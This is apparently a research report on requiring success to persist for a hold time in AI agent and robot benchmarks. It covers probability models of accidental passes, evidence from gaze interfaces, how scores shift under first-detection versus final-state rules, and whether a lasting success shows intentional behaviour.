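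Researchers often choose the length of the hold by precedent. Li and colleagues say that their two-second condition is the same as in previous work. Requiring a hold is not standard across robot simulators. Metaworld counts a success when it is first detected, and neither of the measures recommended in ManiSkill's guide includes a hold. Some of Chen and colleagues' tasks run in ManiSkill and require a one-second hold, but that requirement comes from their benchmark, not from ManiSkill.

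Some tasks should not require a hold. For a goal of arriving somewhere, Yang and colleagues add a hold only if the task specifies one. When a robot has to play the same piano note repeatedly, their evaluator counts a new press only after the robot has released the key. A hold requirement here would reward the robot for keeping the key down instead of playing the note again.

### A stable object and an agent that leaves it alone

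Some stability tests, like Huang and colleagues' check on deposited objects, need no waiting period. When a robot inserts a tube into a rack, Diao and colleagues check the tube's position and angle, and require its speed to be at most 0.08 metres per second and its rotation at most 0.60 radians per second. RobotWorld requires a white mug to be touching the table and detached from the gripper. Speed alone would be a weak test, because an object at the top of a bounce is almost still for a moment. Requiring contact with a support helps rule out that case.

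None of these checks determines what the agent will do next. A robot can knock over a stable mug two seconds later. Such failures are common even for a strong agent. Diao and colleagues examined the stages that GPT-6 Astra reached but did not complete in their five hardest long tasks. In 52.9% of these stages, actions in one stage had disturbed, blocked or undone the result of another. The current physical operation itself had failed in only 23.5%.

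A hold during which the agent keeps control can catch some of this interference, but a failed hold has more than one possible cause. The object may have slipped by itself, or the agent may have moved it. A successful hold is ambiguous too, because what keeps the condition true differs from task to task:

- Collected wood is a self-maintaining outcome, so the agent can do almost anything during the hold.
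- A hovering robot has to keep correcting its position, so an agent that paused completely would fail.
- A map screen stays open until a key closes it, so the agent has to refrain from pressing that key.
- A pop-up message may vanish after a period that the game sets, in which case the agent's behaviour makes no difference.

The SIMA Team's reason for its rule fits the map screen best, because the text there stays visible only if the agent leaves the screen alone. But an agent could still satisfy the hold while moving the mouse or pressing keys that don't affect the map. For some tasks, the team therefore also limits how many actions the agent may take after completing the task.

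## Why does a longer hold time screen out accidents?

A persistence requirement doesn't measure the agent's purpose, so it can screen out accidental completions only if they tend to end sooner than deliberate ones. An agent that opens the map while searching for another menu will probably close it within a second or two, whereas an agent that was told to open the map has no reason to close it. If this difference is typical, a hold of several seconds will reject most of the accidents and few of the deliberate successes. The size of the effect depends on how often accidents happen and how long they last.

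### A random agent and a map screen

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent presses keys at random and opens the map an average of four times per attempt, for an average of one second each time.

Suppose the visits happen independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events. Suppose also that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, which means that a visit is equally likely to end in the next instant however long it has lasted. This suits random key presses, which don't depend on how long the map has been open.

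The probability that a visit lasts at least $h$ seconds is then $e^{-h}$. About 5% of visits last three seconds, and 0.7% last five. The expected number of visits that outlast the hold is $4e^{-h}$, and the attempt passes if there is at least one:

$$P_{\text{acc}}(h) = 1 - e^{-4e^{-h}}$$

Under the first-detection rule, $h$ is zero and the random agent passes about 98% of its attempts. It passes 18% with a three-second hold and 2.7% with a five-second hold.

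A short hold screens out few accidents. If the map has to stay open for one second, the average length of a visit, 77% of random attempts still pass, because the agent usually opens the map several times and only one visit has to last long enough. Once few visits last as long as the hold, each extra second divides the pass rate by about 2.7. Agents that open the map more often need only a slightly longer hold. If the agent opened the map eight times per attempt instead of four, adding 0.7 seconds to the hold would bring its pass rate back to where it was.

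Hospital alarms provide a rough check on the exponential assumption, because many monitors wait before sounding in case the patient's reading recovers. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a review, describes 316,688 alarms recorded for 6,701 trauma patients. A two-second delay would have removed 25% of them and a five-second delay 49%. If alarms ended at a constant rate and a two-second delay removed 25%, a five-second delay would remove 51%.

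The same delay can be far less useful when the events last longer. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* projects that, at one alarm threshold, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds reduces low-oxygen alarms for general-ward patients from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. At that rate, another five seconds of delay removes only about 13% of the remaining alarms, compared with more than 99% of the visits in the map example.

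### From pass rates to purposes

The model gives the probability that a random agent passes. Someone reading a benchmark result needs the reverse, the probability that an agent that passed was acting on purpose. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. If a share $\pi$ of all attempts are purposeful, and a fraction $q$ of those open the map and keep it open for the hold time, then

$$P(\text{purposeful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{acc}}(h)}$$

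The table uses $q$ = 80% throughout. The last two columns differ only in how many of the attempts were purposeful to begin with.

| Hold time | Random attempts that pass | Purposeful share of passes, if half of attempts are purposeful | Purposeful share of passes, if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first detection) | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| 1 s | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| 3 s | 18% | 82% | 33% |
| 5 s | 2.7% | 97% | 77% |

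Under first detection, a pass is slight evidence that the attempt was not purposeful. Half of the attempts in this example were purposeful, but only 45% of the passes came from purposeful attempts, because the random agent opens the map more reliably than the purposeful one.

In this sense, a persistence requirement can "select for" intentional behaviour, as the SIMA Team puts it. Purposeful attempts make up a larger share of those that pass, but the hold does not make any particular agent more purposeful. The last column also shows that the same five-second hold leaves much more doubt when purposeful attempts are rare.

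Some eye-controlled interfaces use this reasoning. A user selects a link by looking at it for long enough. *Using Variable Dwell Time to Accelerate Gaze-Based Web Browsing with Two-Step Selection* (2017) describes a method that estimates from the user's earlier eye movements how likely they are to want each link, and requires a shorter look at the likelier ones. A benchmark could not fairly do the same, because agents with a good reputation would face an easier test.

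### Accidents that last

The model assumes that every accidental visit ends soon. Suppose instead that a tenth of them never end, perhaps because opening the map disables the keys that the agent has been pressing. The agent then has 0.4 permanent visits per attempt on average, and the probability of at least one is

$$1 - e^{-0.4} \approx 33\%$$

About a third of random attempts now pass, however long the hold is. With a five-second hold, 35% of them pass, and 70% of all passes are purposeful instead of 97%. An hour-long hold would raise that share only to 71%.

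A longer hold reduces the share of accidental passes only if purposeful visits are more likely than accidental ones to outlast it. If both are equally likely to outlast it, the mix of passes stays much the same. This happens with self-maintaining outcomes, such as the bowl on the stove.

A longer hold time can even raise the share of accidents among the attempts that pass. An agent that opens the map as instructed, reads it and closes it may spend less time on the map screen than an agent that gets there by accident and stops acting. Lengthening the hold would then remove the purposeful attempts first.

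### Why frame probabilities cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities for individual frames makes holds look far more effective than they are. Suppose that each random attempt in the example lasts 40 seconds, so that the map is on the screen about 10% of the time. An evaluator that reads ten frames per second needs 30 true frames in a row for a three-second hold. The chance of an accidental pass is still 18%, but raising 10% to the 30th power gives $10^{-30}$, which suggests that an accidental pass will never happen.

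The multiplication would be valid only if each frame were independent of the one before. But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If the map is open in one frame, the same visit has about a 90% chance of continuing to the next. The probability that any particular run of 30 frames is true is therefore roughly

$$0.1 \times 0.905^{29} \approx 0.5\%$$

An attempt also contains hundreds of overlapping runs, any of which would be enough to pass. The shortcut is also flawed because reading the screen twice as often would change its answer from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-60}$, even though the agent would behave exactly as before.

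Researchers who study human control signals allow for this correlation between nearby samples. Isomoto, Yamanaka and Shizuki (2022), in *Dwell Selection with ML-based Intent Prediction Using Only Gaze Data*, averaged their eye-tracking data over tenths of a second, partly because gaze barely changes between samples taken less than a thousandth of a second apart. Willett, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, simulated cursors controlled by brain signals and used an autoregressive noise model, in which each value depends partly on earlier ones.

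Multiplying probabilities does work for detector errors that are independent. Suppose a text reader wrongly detects the map's title in 1% of frames, at random. Over 400 frames, accepting the first detection would pass 98% of attempts in which the map never opened. Requiring two detections in a row would reduce this to about 4%, and requiring three would reduce it to 0.04%. A hold of only a few frames is therefore enough to screen out random detector errors, and a hold of several seconds is useful mainly against real visits to the map.

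*Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) proposes a similar safeguard for software that warns of problems in business processes. The software raises an alarm only if the predicted risk stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive events, so one unstable prediction cannot trigger it.

### When the text reader misses a frame

A detector can also make the opposite error and overlook text that is there. If it misses 5% of frames independently, the probability that it reads all 30 frames of a true three-second hold is

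$$0.95^{30} \approx 21\%$$

The agent fails nearly four times in five even though it did everything right. Keeping the map open for longer gives the counter a chance to restart, but an agent that kept it open for six seconds would still pass only about 54% of the time. A strict hold can therefore make an evaluator very inaccurate even when its text reader is fairly accurate.

One remedy is k-of-n voting, which passes the agent if the condition is true in at least $k$ of the last $n$ frames. Requiring 27 of 30 frames would pass 94% of true three-second holds, and requiring 25 would pass 99.7%. Eye-control interfaces use the same idea. *Investigating the Effect of Encumbrance on Gaze- and Touch-based Target Acquisition* (2025) requires at least 70% of the gaze points in a half-second window to be on the target, because eye tracking on a handheld device is noisy. *Mind the Gaze* (2025) also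 uses 70%, so that small deviations do not reset the timer.

Tolerating some missed frames lets more accidents through. If only 27 of 30 frames have to meet the condition, a visit of 2.7 seconds is long enough, and at least 24% of the random agent's attempts would pass instead of 18%. If only 70% of the frames have to meet it, at least 39% would pass. Two short visits separated by a brief gap can also add up to enough frames to pass.

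A short grace period is another remedy. If the counter resets only after two misses in a row, about 93% of true 30-frame holds pass at the same 5% miss rate. Unlike with voting, a hold can pass despite many misses, as long as no two are consecutive.

Both remedies work less well if the misses come in blocks, for example when a bright background hides the text for a second. Suppose the reader still misses 5% of frames, but always in blocks of ten. The strict rule now passes about 80% of true holds, because most holds contain no block. But 27-of-30 voting passes few of the others, since most blocks that interrupt a hold remove more than three frames from it. The overall error rate is therefore not enough to predict how a detector will behave during a hold.

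A more lenient rule adds up all the time spent in the goal state. In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, two participants, T5 and T6, could select a key by keeping the cursor on it for one second, and leaving the key reset the timer. For a third, T7, each key's timer kept its count when the cursor left, and the key was selected once the total reached 1.5 seconds. Adding up visits helps a person whose cursor drifts, but it would often let the random agent pass, because its brief visits would total three seconds or more in about 57% of attempts.

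### What happens when people have to hold

Designers of eye-controlled interfaces have known about the trade-off between accidents and delay for decades. A system that reacts to every look will activate whatever the user happens to see. Designers call this the Midas touch problem, after the king whose touch turned everything to gold. The usual solution is to require a longer look, whose required duration, the dwell time, is a hold time in the sense used for AI agents. Users can report what they meant to do, so studies of these interfaces can measure accidental selections directly.

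In *EEG Negativity in Fixations Used for Gaze-Based Control* (Shishkin, Nuzhdin and colleagues, 2016), eight people played a puzzle game with their eyes. To move a ball, a player looked at a button that switched control on, then at the ball, then at an empty cell. While control was off, looking at a ball had no effect, and the researchers recorded how often these spontaneous looks lasted longer than the hold time.

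The average player made 158.6 spontaneous looks long enough to count as a selection when the hold was half a second, but only 10.8 when it was one second. Deliberate looks fell only from 460.8 to 364.1, so their share of all sufficiently long looks rose from 74% to 97%. These shares partly reflect the design of the game, which regularly made players wait ten seconds before they could move again. The longer hold also slowed the game, and each player made about 120 moves instead of 150 in the same maximum playing time.

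The extra half-second removed 93% of the long spontaneous looks, but it would remove only 39% of long visits in the map example. People's idle glances evidently have a sharper upper limit than the exponential model allows, so a hold time screens them out unusually well.

Longer holds eventually cause errors of their own. In *GaVe* (2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues tested an eye-controlled vending machine with 22 people and 3,168 trials. A webcam tracked their eyes while they chose a group of items and then an item from it. An error was either a wrong selection or ten seconds without any selection. The results below are for people sitting 45 centimetres from the screen, with a medium-sized neutral area in the middle of the screen.

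| Hold time | Trials with an error | Average time to choose an item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 35% | 4.2 s |
| 0.8 s | 16% | 6.1 s |
| 1.0 s | 7% | 6.9 s |
| 1.2 s | 16% | 8.7 s |

Across all conditions, wrong selections became rarer with each increase in the hold time, while failures to select anything became more common. The two kinds of error combined were least common at one second. Choosing an item takes two selections, so raising the hold from 0.5 to 1.2 seconds adds 1.4 seconds of required looking, but the average time rose by about 4.5 seconds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that long holds strain the eyes, and that people more often looked away too early and had to try again.

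Brain-controlled cursors show the same pattern. Willett and colleagues fitted a computer model to recordings from one participant, then simulated typing on a 36-key screen keyboard with different hold times, finding the best cursor speed and smoothing for each. Typing conveyed the most information per second with a one-second hold, when 93% of selections were correct. Shorter holds caused more accidental selections of nearby keys. Raising accuracy above 99% required a 1.6-second hold. The best hold time for typing allows some errors because the user can correct them, but an evaluator's single verdict leaves no chance for correction.

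A separate click signal can replace the hold time. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, a participant moved a cursor and selected targets by attempting to click, and chose the correct target in 93% of 1,263 trials. Of the 111 clicks that missed the intended target, 107 were within half a grid cell of it. Most errors therefore came from imprecise aim rather than unintended clicks.

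How well a given hold time screens out accidents also depends on the task. Isomoto and colleagues asked 24 students to select items by looking at them for 0.6 seconds, with their gaze almost still, and to report after each selection whether they had intended it. The students had not intended 0.9% of selections when typing letters, 6.8% when choosing words from a menu, 14.5% when choosing images and 41% when choosing sentences, which they had to read and think about first. When the students watched videos for ten minutes each, the system detected 10,586 looks that would have counted as selections, or about 44 per person per minute.

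The layout of a screen also affects how often people select things by accident. In *GazeBlend* (2025), people controlled a phone by looking at it, and 41% of selections on the home screen were false, compared with 5% in the music player. Many of the accidents happened as people looked from a navigation button toward the player, with other targets on the way. A longer hold helps little when accidents are already rare. *Improving Eye–Computer Interaction Interface Design* found accuracy of about 97% or more at all four hold times it tested, probably because the task was easy.

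These results support the general trade-off, but the specific numbers do not apply directly to AI agents. A person using a gaze interface knows about the hold and keeps looking until the button responds. An agent that has never learned to wait may complete its task and immediately start something else, so its purposeful visits could be as short as its accidental ones.

Like the stuck map screen, a person's gaze can stay in place long enough to meet a hold requirement by accident. Isomoto and colleagues point out that even a five-second hold will not prevent an unwanted selection if the user stares at something while thinking. They trained a model to predict intent from the two seconds of eye movements and pupil changes before the system detects a look. Twelve people then explored a dictionary-like interface, with the required look still set at 0.6 seconds. Among targets that people had to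 search for or read, 89% of selections were unwanted when the system considered duration alone. Requiring a steady gaze reduced this to 64%, and adding the model reduced it to 24%. The improvement came from evidence about how the person was looking, which a longer hold would not have provided.

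## How much do scores change when success has to last?

Requiring success to last can leave a policy's score unchanged or remove most of it. To measure the drop, researchers have to score the same rollouts under two rules, because two separate evaluations would also differ in starting positions and luck. If every rollout continues to its time limit, the two success rates are related by

$$R_{\text{end}} = R_{\text{once}} \times k$$

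$R_{\text{once}}$ is the share of rollouts that meet the success condition at least once, and $R_{\text{end}}$ is the share that meet it at the end. Retention, $k$, is the share of rollouts reaching the condition that still meet it at the end, so $R_{\text{end}} = k R_{\text{once}}$. A policy that reaches its goal 90% of the time with 70% retention scores 63% under the final-state rule. One that reaches it 80% of the time with 90% retention scores 72%, so it ranks higher under this rule even though it reaches the goal less often.

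Most published comparisons compare scores based on first detection with scores based on the final state, not with scores that require success to last for a set time. Retention is therefore only a rough guide to how a hold time would change scores, because an attempt can pass the final-state check and fail the hold requirement, or the reverse.

### One more second with two mugs

Mensah and Kress-Gazit tested a hold directly. In their LIBERO task, a robot has to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate. The success condition requires each mug to touch its plate, with the mug's centre higher than the plate's centre and less than 30 millimetres from it horizontally. The policy OpenVLA-OFT passed 47 of 50 attempts.

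Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran the 47 successes and let the policy act for one more second after each. Every rerun matched the original simulator states exactly up to the first success. The goal held throughout the extra second in only 16 of the 47. Counting the other 31 as failures would lower the policy's score from 94% to 32%. Because the sample is small, the long-run share of successes that last the extra second could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 48%.

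In trial 37, the benchmark recorded success when the second mug was touching its plate but the gripper was still holding it. Over the next second, the robot lifted the mug again by 26.5 millimetres.

This does not show that trial 37 failed, or that all 31 lapses were failures. The mug touches the plate before the robot releases it, and the robot may lift it slightly to correct its position, then set it down and let go. The goal also counts as not having held if contact breaks for a single control step during the second. Two seconds later, some of the 31 mugs may have been resting on their plates and others may have ended up on the table, but one extra second is too short to tell which. Mensah and Kress-Gazit conclude only that some of the success verdicts are premature and that some rollouts may deserve to be counted as failures.

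The distance limit also affects scores on this task, but in the opposite direction. Another policy, π0.5, passed 45 of 50 attempts. In all five failures, both mugs were resting on their plates, and the measurements were within 4 millimetres of the limit. Counting those attempts as successes would raise π0.5's score from 90% to 100%. With a hold rule added, the faulty distance condition would still have rejected all five.

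### Pushing a cube and lifting one

An older study, *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), recorded success in several ways for thousands of attempts on real robots. It used TriFinger, a robot with three arms around a small arena. In one task, the robot pushes a cube to within 2 centimetres of a target on the floor. In the other, it lifts the cube to a target in the air and must also match a target orientation to within 22 degrees. A pushing episode lasts 15 seconds and a lifting episode lasts 30.

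The study separates three notions of success:

- Momentary success means that the cube is at the goal at a single time step.
- Transient success means that the cube was at the goal at some point in the episode, which is the first-detection rule.
- Success without a qualifier means that the cube is at the goal when the episode ends, which is the final-state rule.

Gürtler and colleagues made the final state their main measure because reaching a goal briefly is much easier than staying there. They note that in the pushing task, the cube is much more likely to pass through the goal by accident than to stay there under the robot's control.

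They recorded an expert policy and a mixture, half from the expert and half from a weaker policy with random noise added to its actions. They published the expert half separately, so subtracting it from the mixture gives approximate rates for the weaker policy.

| Task and policy | At the goal at some point | At the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing in simulation, expert | 95% | 95% |
| Pushing in simulation, weaker policy | about 78% | about 12% |
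| Pushing on real robots, expert | 98% | 92% |
| Pushing on real robots, weaker policy | about 46% | about 10% |
| Lifting in simulation, expert | 97% | 87% |
| Lifting in simulation, weaker policy | about 88% | about 12% |
| Lifting on real robots, expert | 87% | 67% |
| Lifting on real robots, weaker policy | about 46% | about 12% |

On real robots, the expert lost 6 points when pushing and 20 when lifting. A pushed cube rests on the floor, so it stays at the target if left alone. A lifted cube stays in place only while the fingers keep a stable grip. Noise and delay in the robot's estimate of the cube's position disturb that grip. Reacting to the noise can make the fingers shake. The estimate is also updated only ten times per second and arrives 100 to 200 milliseconds late, while the policy sends commands 50 times per second. Even by themselves, the fingers can vibrate and let the cube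 slip. After a drop, the robot may have to turn the cube over, grasp it and lift it again, often without enough time left.

Gürtler and colleagues also tried an expert that averaged its commands over time to make its movements smoother. It dropped the cube less often, particularly late in the episode. It reached the goal in 82% of episodes but was there at the end in only 64%, so it kept 78% of its successes, about the same share as the original expert's 77%.

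Scoring success at first detection can hide a large gap between policies. In the simulated lifting task, the weaker policy is only 9 points behind the expert if reaching the goal once is enough, but 75 points behind if success is judged at the end of the episode. The difference comes from how long each policy stays at the goal. In simulated pushing episodes that reached the goal, the expert kept the cube there for an average of nearly 14 of the 15 seconds, while the weaker policy kept it there for about two seconds in total. Requiring a hold of several seconds would probably reject most of the weaker policy's passes and almost none of the expert's.

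These visits were short because the weaker policy had poor control over the cube. It is an earlier version of the expert from the same training run and was trained for the same goal, so its failure to stay there is not evidence that it was pursuing a different one.

### Does the ranking of policies change?

Requiring success to last can change the ranking of methods on a single task even if the ranking stays the same on average. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot arms with three kinds of reward and scored the resulting policies under both rules. The first was the hand-written reward that comes with ManiSkill. The second came from Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward code from a description of the task. The third came from the paper's own method, which derives requirements in signal temporal logic from a video of the task and rewards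 the robot for meeting them. The training method and budget were the same for all three, and each evaluation used 128 episodes.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that met ManiSkill's own success condition at least once, then the percentage that met it at the end.

| Task | ManiSkill's reward | Text2Reward | Video2STL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | about 100 → 84 | about 65 → 23 | 95 → 93 |
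| Stack cubes | 73 → 52 | 98 → 96 | 98 → 95 |
| Stand a peg upright | 98 → 47 | 97 → 50 | 59 → 5 |
| Place a sphere | 55 → 55 | not solved | 91 → 75 |
| Average | 81.5 → 59.5 | 65.0 → 42.3 | 85.8 → 67.0 |

The approximate figures for pushing a cube are calculated from the averages and the results on the other tasks. The figure for Text2Reward also depends on the assumption that it scored zero on placing a sphere.

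Video2STL has the highest average score under both rules, and Text2Reward has the lowest. All three averages fall by 19 to 23 points when success has to last. From the averages alone, one might conclude that the choice of rule shifts every score by about 20 points and has no other effect.

The results for individual tasks are different. On the cube-pushing task, ManiSkill's reward scores about 5 points higher than Video2STL under first detection and about 9 points lower when success is checked at the end. Each gap is between two and three standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance, but the reversal is based on only 128 episodes per policy. The top two policies on the peg task also swap places, but their scores are too close under both rules for the swap to mean much.

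A cube on a table does not move away by itself, so a policy that got it to the target and then lost it must have kept pushing it or bumped into it. Retention can also differ between policies on the same task with the same success condition. When placing a sphere, the policy trained with ManiSkill's reward kept every success, while the Video2STL policy lost 16 points. The Video2STL policy still finished 20 points ahead because it had reached the goal much more often.

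The peg results are harder to interpret. ManiSkill's condition requires the peg to be upright near the table, and a peg still in the gripper can satisfy it. Video2STL also required the robot to release the peg and leave it still, so the policy learned to let go, and the tall, narrow peg often fell over. Atasever and colleagues trace this to a tolerance in their own formula, which counted the peg as upright at tilts of up to 15.9 degrees, although it tips over at 11.8. A policy that never let go would have avoided this problem and passed at the end. The final-state rule thus penalised an attempt to finish the task properly, because ManiSkill's success condition did not require the robot to release the peg.

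### More time to succeed, and more time to undo it

A longer rollout can't lower a policy's score under first detection, but it can under the final-state rule, because the policy has more time to leave the goal as well as to reach it.

Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of ending a rollout for policies from the π family in *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of simulated homes and robot tasks. One was oracle stopping, which scores an agent as if it had stopped at its best moment and amounts to first detection when the condition is true-or-false. The other ran each rollout for a fixed length of 300 steps. The policies sometimes reached a successful state and then undid it before the rollout ended.

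Kim and colleagues conclude that the same policies also benefit from having time to retry. When picking up objects, π0 closed and opened its gripper on the object an average of 4.63 times before succeeding, with a median of 3. The newer π0.5 averaged 2.65, with a median of 1. Cutting the rollouts short would therefore keep some successes from being undone but prevent others from happening. Final-state scores are comparable only if the time limits match, even for the same policy and task.

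### Persistence mixed with other changes

The published results for SIMA 2 do not show how much its persistence requirement changes scores. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 1 has lower success rates on the revised tasks than on the original ones, and attributes this to a harder evaluation. The team highlights three changes: the persistence requirement, the limit on actions after completion, and many more tasks in which the agent has to complete every instruction in a sequence.

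The team also added new tasks and extended automatic and human scoring to more games. Any of these changes could have lowered SIMA 1's score. Sequences alone can have a large effect. An agent that completes each instruction 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes a sequence of three only 51% of the time. The team does not report the effect of persistence separately. To isolate it, they could score the same recordings of SIMA 1 twice, once counting success at the first text detection and once requiring the hold.

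SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 probably does not depend on the new rule. SIMA 2's average success rate is roughly twice SIMA 1's both on the automatically scored tasks, some of which require persistence, and on the tasks judged by human raters, who do not use the text check.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, did score the same rollouts twice, but they too changed more than how long success had to last. They used language models to look for errors in the success checks of three robot benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, and found 61 defects across 49 tasks. In 40 of these defects, the check accepted an execution that did not satisfy the instruction, and in the other 21 it rejected one that did. One check accepted a stack of three blocks that was already toppling. Another accepted a mouse that the gripper was still holding 21 centimetres above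 its stand, because the check used the command to open the gripper instead of testing whether the fingers had let go.

The repaired checks measure the physical state, match their conditions to the instruction and count a success only after the conditions have held for one second. For any one policy, the original and repaired checks disagree on at most 9.1% of rollouts. This figure combines all the repairs and counts disagreements in both directions. If one failure becomes a success and one success becomes a failure, two verdicts change but the success rate stays the same.

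A maximum of 9.1% seems small beside the two-mug reruns, in which two-thirds of the successes lapsed. The figures cover different policies and tasks, and the tests also time the hold differently. The two-mug test required the goal to hold throughout the first second after it was met. Song and colleagues' checks count a success once the conditions have held for a second, so a robot that adjusts an object and then leaves it alone can still pass. Their requirement also appears easy for a competent robot to meet, since the repaired checks accepted 1,233 episodes by the scripted programs that demonstrate the tasks.

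### Scores from different papers

Published results often use first detection, and the rule may appear only in an appendix. *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a paper on a system for training vision-language-action policies, uses first detection unless otherwise stated. *SOLE-R1* also uses it on four families of simulated tasks. Its evaluation episodes run for a fixed number of steps, so the same runs could also have been scored on their final states.

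*NestedVLA* (2026), which combines robot skills learned in separate training runs, reports `success_once` for Metaworld and ManiSkill but `success_at_end` for CALVIN, a benchmark of longer tasks. It defines `success_at_end` for CALVIN as completing all five sub-tasks in a chain, while in ManiSkill the same label means that a single condition is true in the last step. A reader relying on the labels could mistake a difference in task length for a difference in persistence.

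The choice of success rule can change scores more than the variation researchers usually report. In *NestedVLA*, repeating an evaluation with a different random seed typically changes the result by 2.7 percentage points. Atasever and colleagues' averages fall by about 20 points when the task must be complete at the end of a run, rather than at any point during it.

Comparing scores measured under different rules can therefore create a gap that has little to do with the policies. Gürtler and colleagues observe that the expert reaches the goal at some point in 87% of its recorded episodes of real lifting, while the best policy trained on those recordings succeeds in only 57%. They use this comparison to show that the recordings contain useful stretches that a better training method could combine. It would be misleading as a comparison of the two policies, because the 57% counts only episodes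 that end at the goal. The expert succeeds in 67% of episodes under that rule, so the gap is 10 points instead of 30.

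## Does lasting success show that the agent was pursuing the goal?

Requiring success to last can lower scores without testing whether the agent was pursuing the goal. An agent can keep a success condition true while following a different instruction or doing nothing. In *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) gave simulated robots a new instruction partway through a task. In 40 of 94 tests, the robot met the new goal and held it for about half a second. In 37 of those 40, a second run from the same state also met and held the new goal, though the robot still had the old instruction.

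To find out what an agent is pursuing, an evaluator has to change something, such as the instruction or the position of an object, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### Three meanings of "intentional"

The SIMA Team's claim is that persistence selects for "more intentional behavior". Behaviour can be intentional in at least three senses:

- It is instruction-dependent if the agent would have acted differently under a different instruction.
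- It is goal-directed if the agent corrects for disturbances, both to reach a result and to keep it.
- It is intentional in the philosopher's sense if it carries out an intention that the agent has.

An agent can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A machine that plays back one fixed movement for each instruction is instruction-dependent, but it would close its gripper on empty air if someone moved the mug. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a woodpecker hunting for grubs as an example of a goal-directed system, and a woodpecker follows no instructions. It is harder to say whether the woodpecker has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes a tradition, dating back at least to Plato and Aristotle, that separates what animals do from what people do intentionally, though some philosophers dispute that division.

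### Why an outcome cannot reveal an intention

The philosopher Donald Davidson developed what is probably the most widely held theory of intentional action. On this theory, an action is intentional if the agent has a desire and a belief that together justify and cause it. Larry goes to the barber intentionally if he wants a haircut, believes he can get one there, and goes for that reason. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions also settle questions and organise later steps. Someone who intends to take a holiday in Daytona Beach stops comparing destinations and books a hotel.

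*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies a similar definition from legal theory to reinforcement learning agents. If training rewards an agent for an outcome, the agent could plausibly count as wanting it. If training also makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to the outcome, the agent might count as believing that those actions work. The paper concedes that this may stretch the idea of belief too far.

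An agent can intend a result and cause it without causing it intentionally. In one of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, yet he does not seem to have killed the victim intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Because the death is permanent, no hold time could distinguish it from a killing that went to plan.

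In another example, a climber is holding a man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, although he never chose to let go.

Several proposed solutions depend on how the agent produced the result. One requires the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber fails this test because his hands would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been stickier. Harry Frankfurt requires the agent to guide the movement while it happens. For more distant results, such as the death in the pig example, other philosophers require events to follow the agent's plan.

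None of these solutions is generally accepted. But sensitivity and guidance both concern what the agent would do if circumstances changed, and an evaluator can test that by changing them. Waiting to see whether the result lasts does not test it, because the circumstances are left as they were.

### From "it lasted" to "it was meant"

Someone who treats a lasting success as a purposeful one is relying on four claims:

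1. The success condition stayed true for the hold time.
2. It stayed true because of what the agent did or avoided doing.
3. The agent behaved that way in order to keep it true.
4. The agent kept it true because the instruction asked for it.

A working persistence requirement establishes that the condition stayed true, apart from detector errors. It does not establish why.

If an outcome maintains itself, as with the bowl on the stove, how long it lasts may have nothing to do with the agent's behaviour.

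Even when an agent could easily have undone a result, its inaction doesn't show whether it meant to keep it. Carter retells Frankfurt's example of a driver who lets a car coast downhill. The driver is happy with the car's speed and direction and may never touch the controls, but he still counts as guiding it because he is ready and able to intervene. If he had fallen asleep on a straight road, the car might have followed the same path. Likewise, an agent stuck on the map screen keeps the map open as reliably as one deliberately leaving it alone.

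An active agent may be keeping the condition true for the sake of another goal. Suppose an agent has to walk to a village, so it opens the map and studies the route for five seconds. It would pass a five-second hold for "open the map", although opening the map was only a step towards reaching the village. Sometimes the condition is true only because the agent has not reached its next step yet. A robot that is putting a bowl in a drawer has to leave the drawer open while it releases the bowl and moves its arm out of the way, so it satisfies "leave the drawer open" during that time even if its next step is to close the drawer.

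Finally, an agent can pursue the right goal without getting it from the instruction, as the policy that *LangForce* trained on images alone did. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested policies without the instructions they had been trained with. Average success across LIBERO's four suites fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for the older π0. When OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on one of these tasks, the instruction may well have made no difference, however long the result lasts.

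### A new goal that held under the old instruction

Jiang, Paris and colleagues built DTU-Bench from LIBERO tasks. While a robot is carrying out one instruction, the evaluator replaces that instruction with another that is possible in the same scene. The benchmark contains 40 such changes of seven types, including changes to the object, the destination and the required final state. Each change can come early, midway or late in the task.

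The robot then has 300 more actions, or about 15 seconds at 20 actions per second. The run continues even if the robot meets the new goal, so the evaluator can record whether the goal was ever true, whether it held for ten consecutive observations, and whether it was true at the end.

The 13 policy configurations averaged a 95.8% success rate on the original object tasks, but only 1.6% when the instruction changed to a different object partway through.

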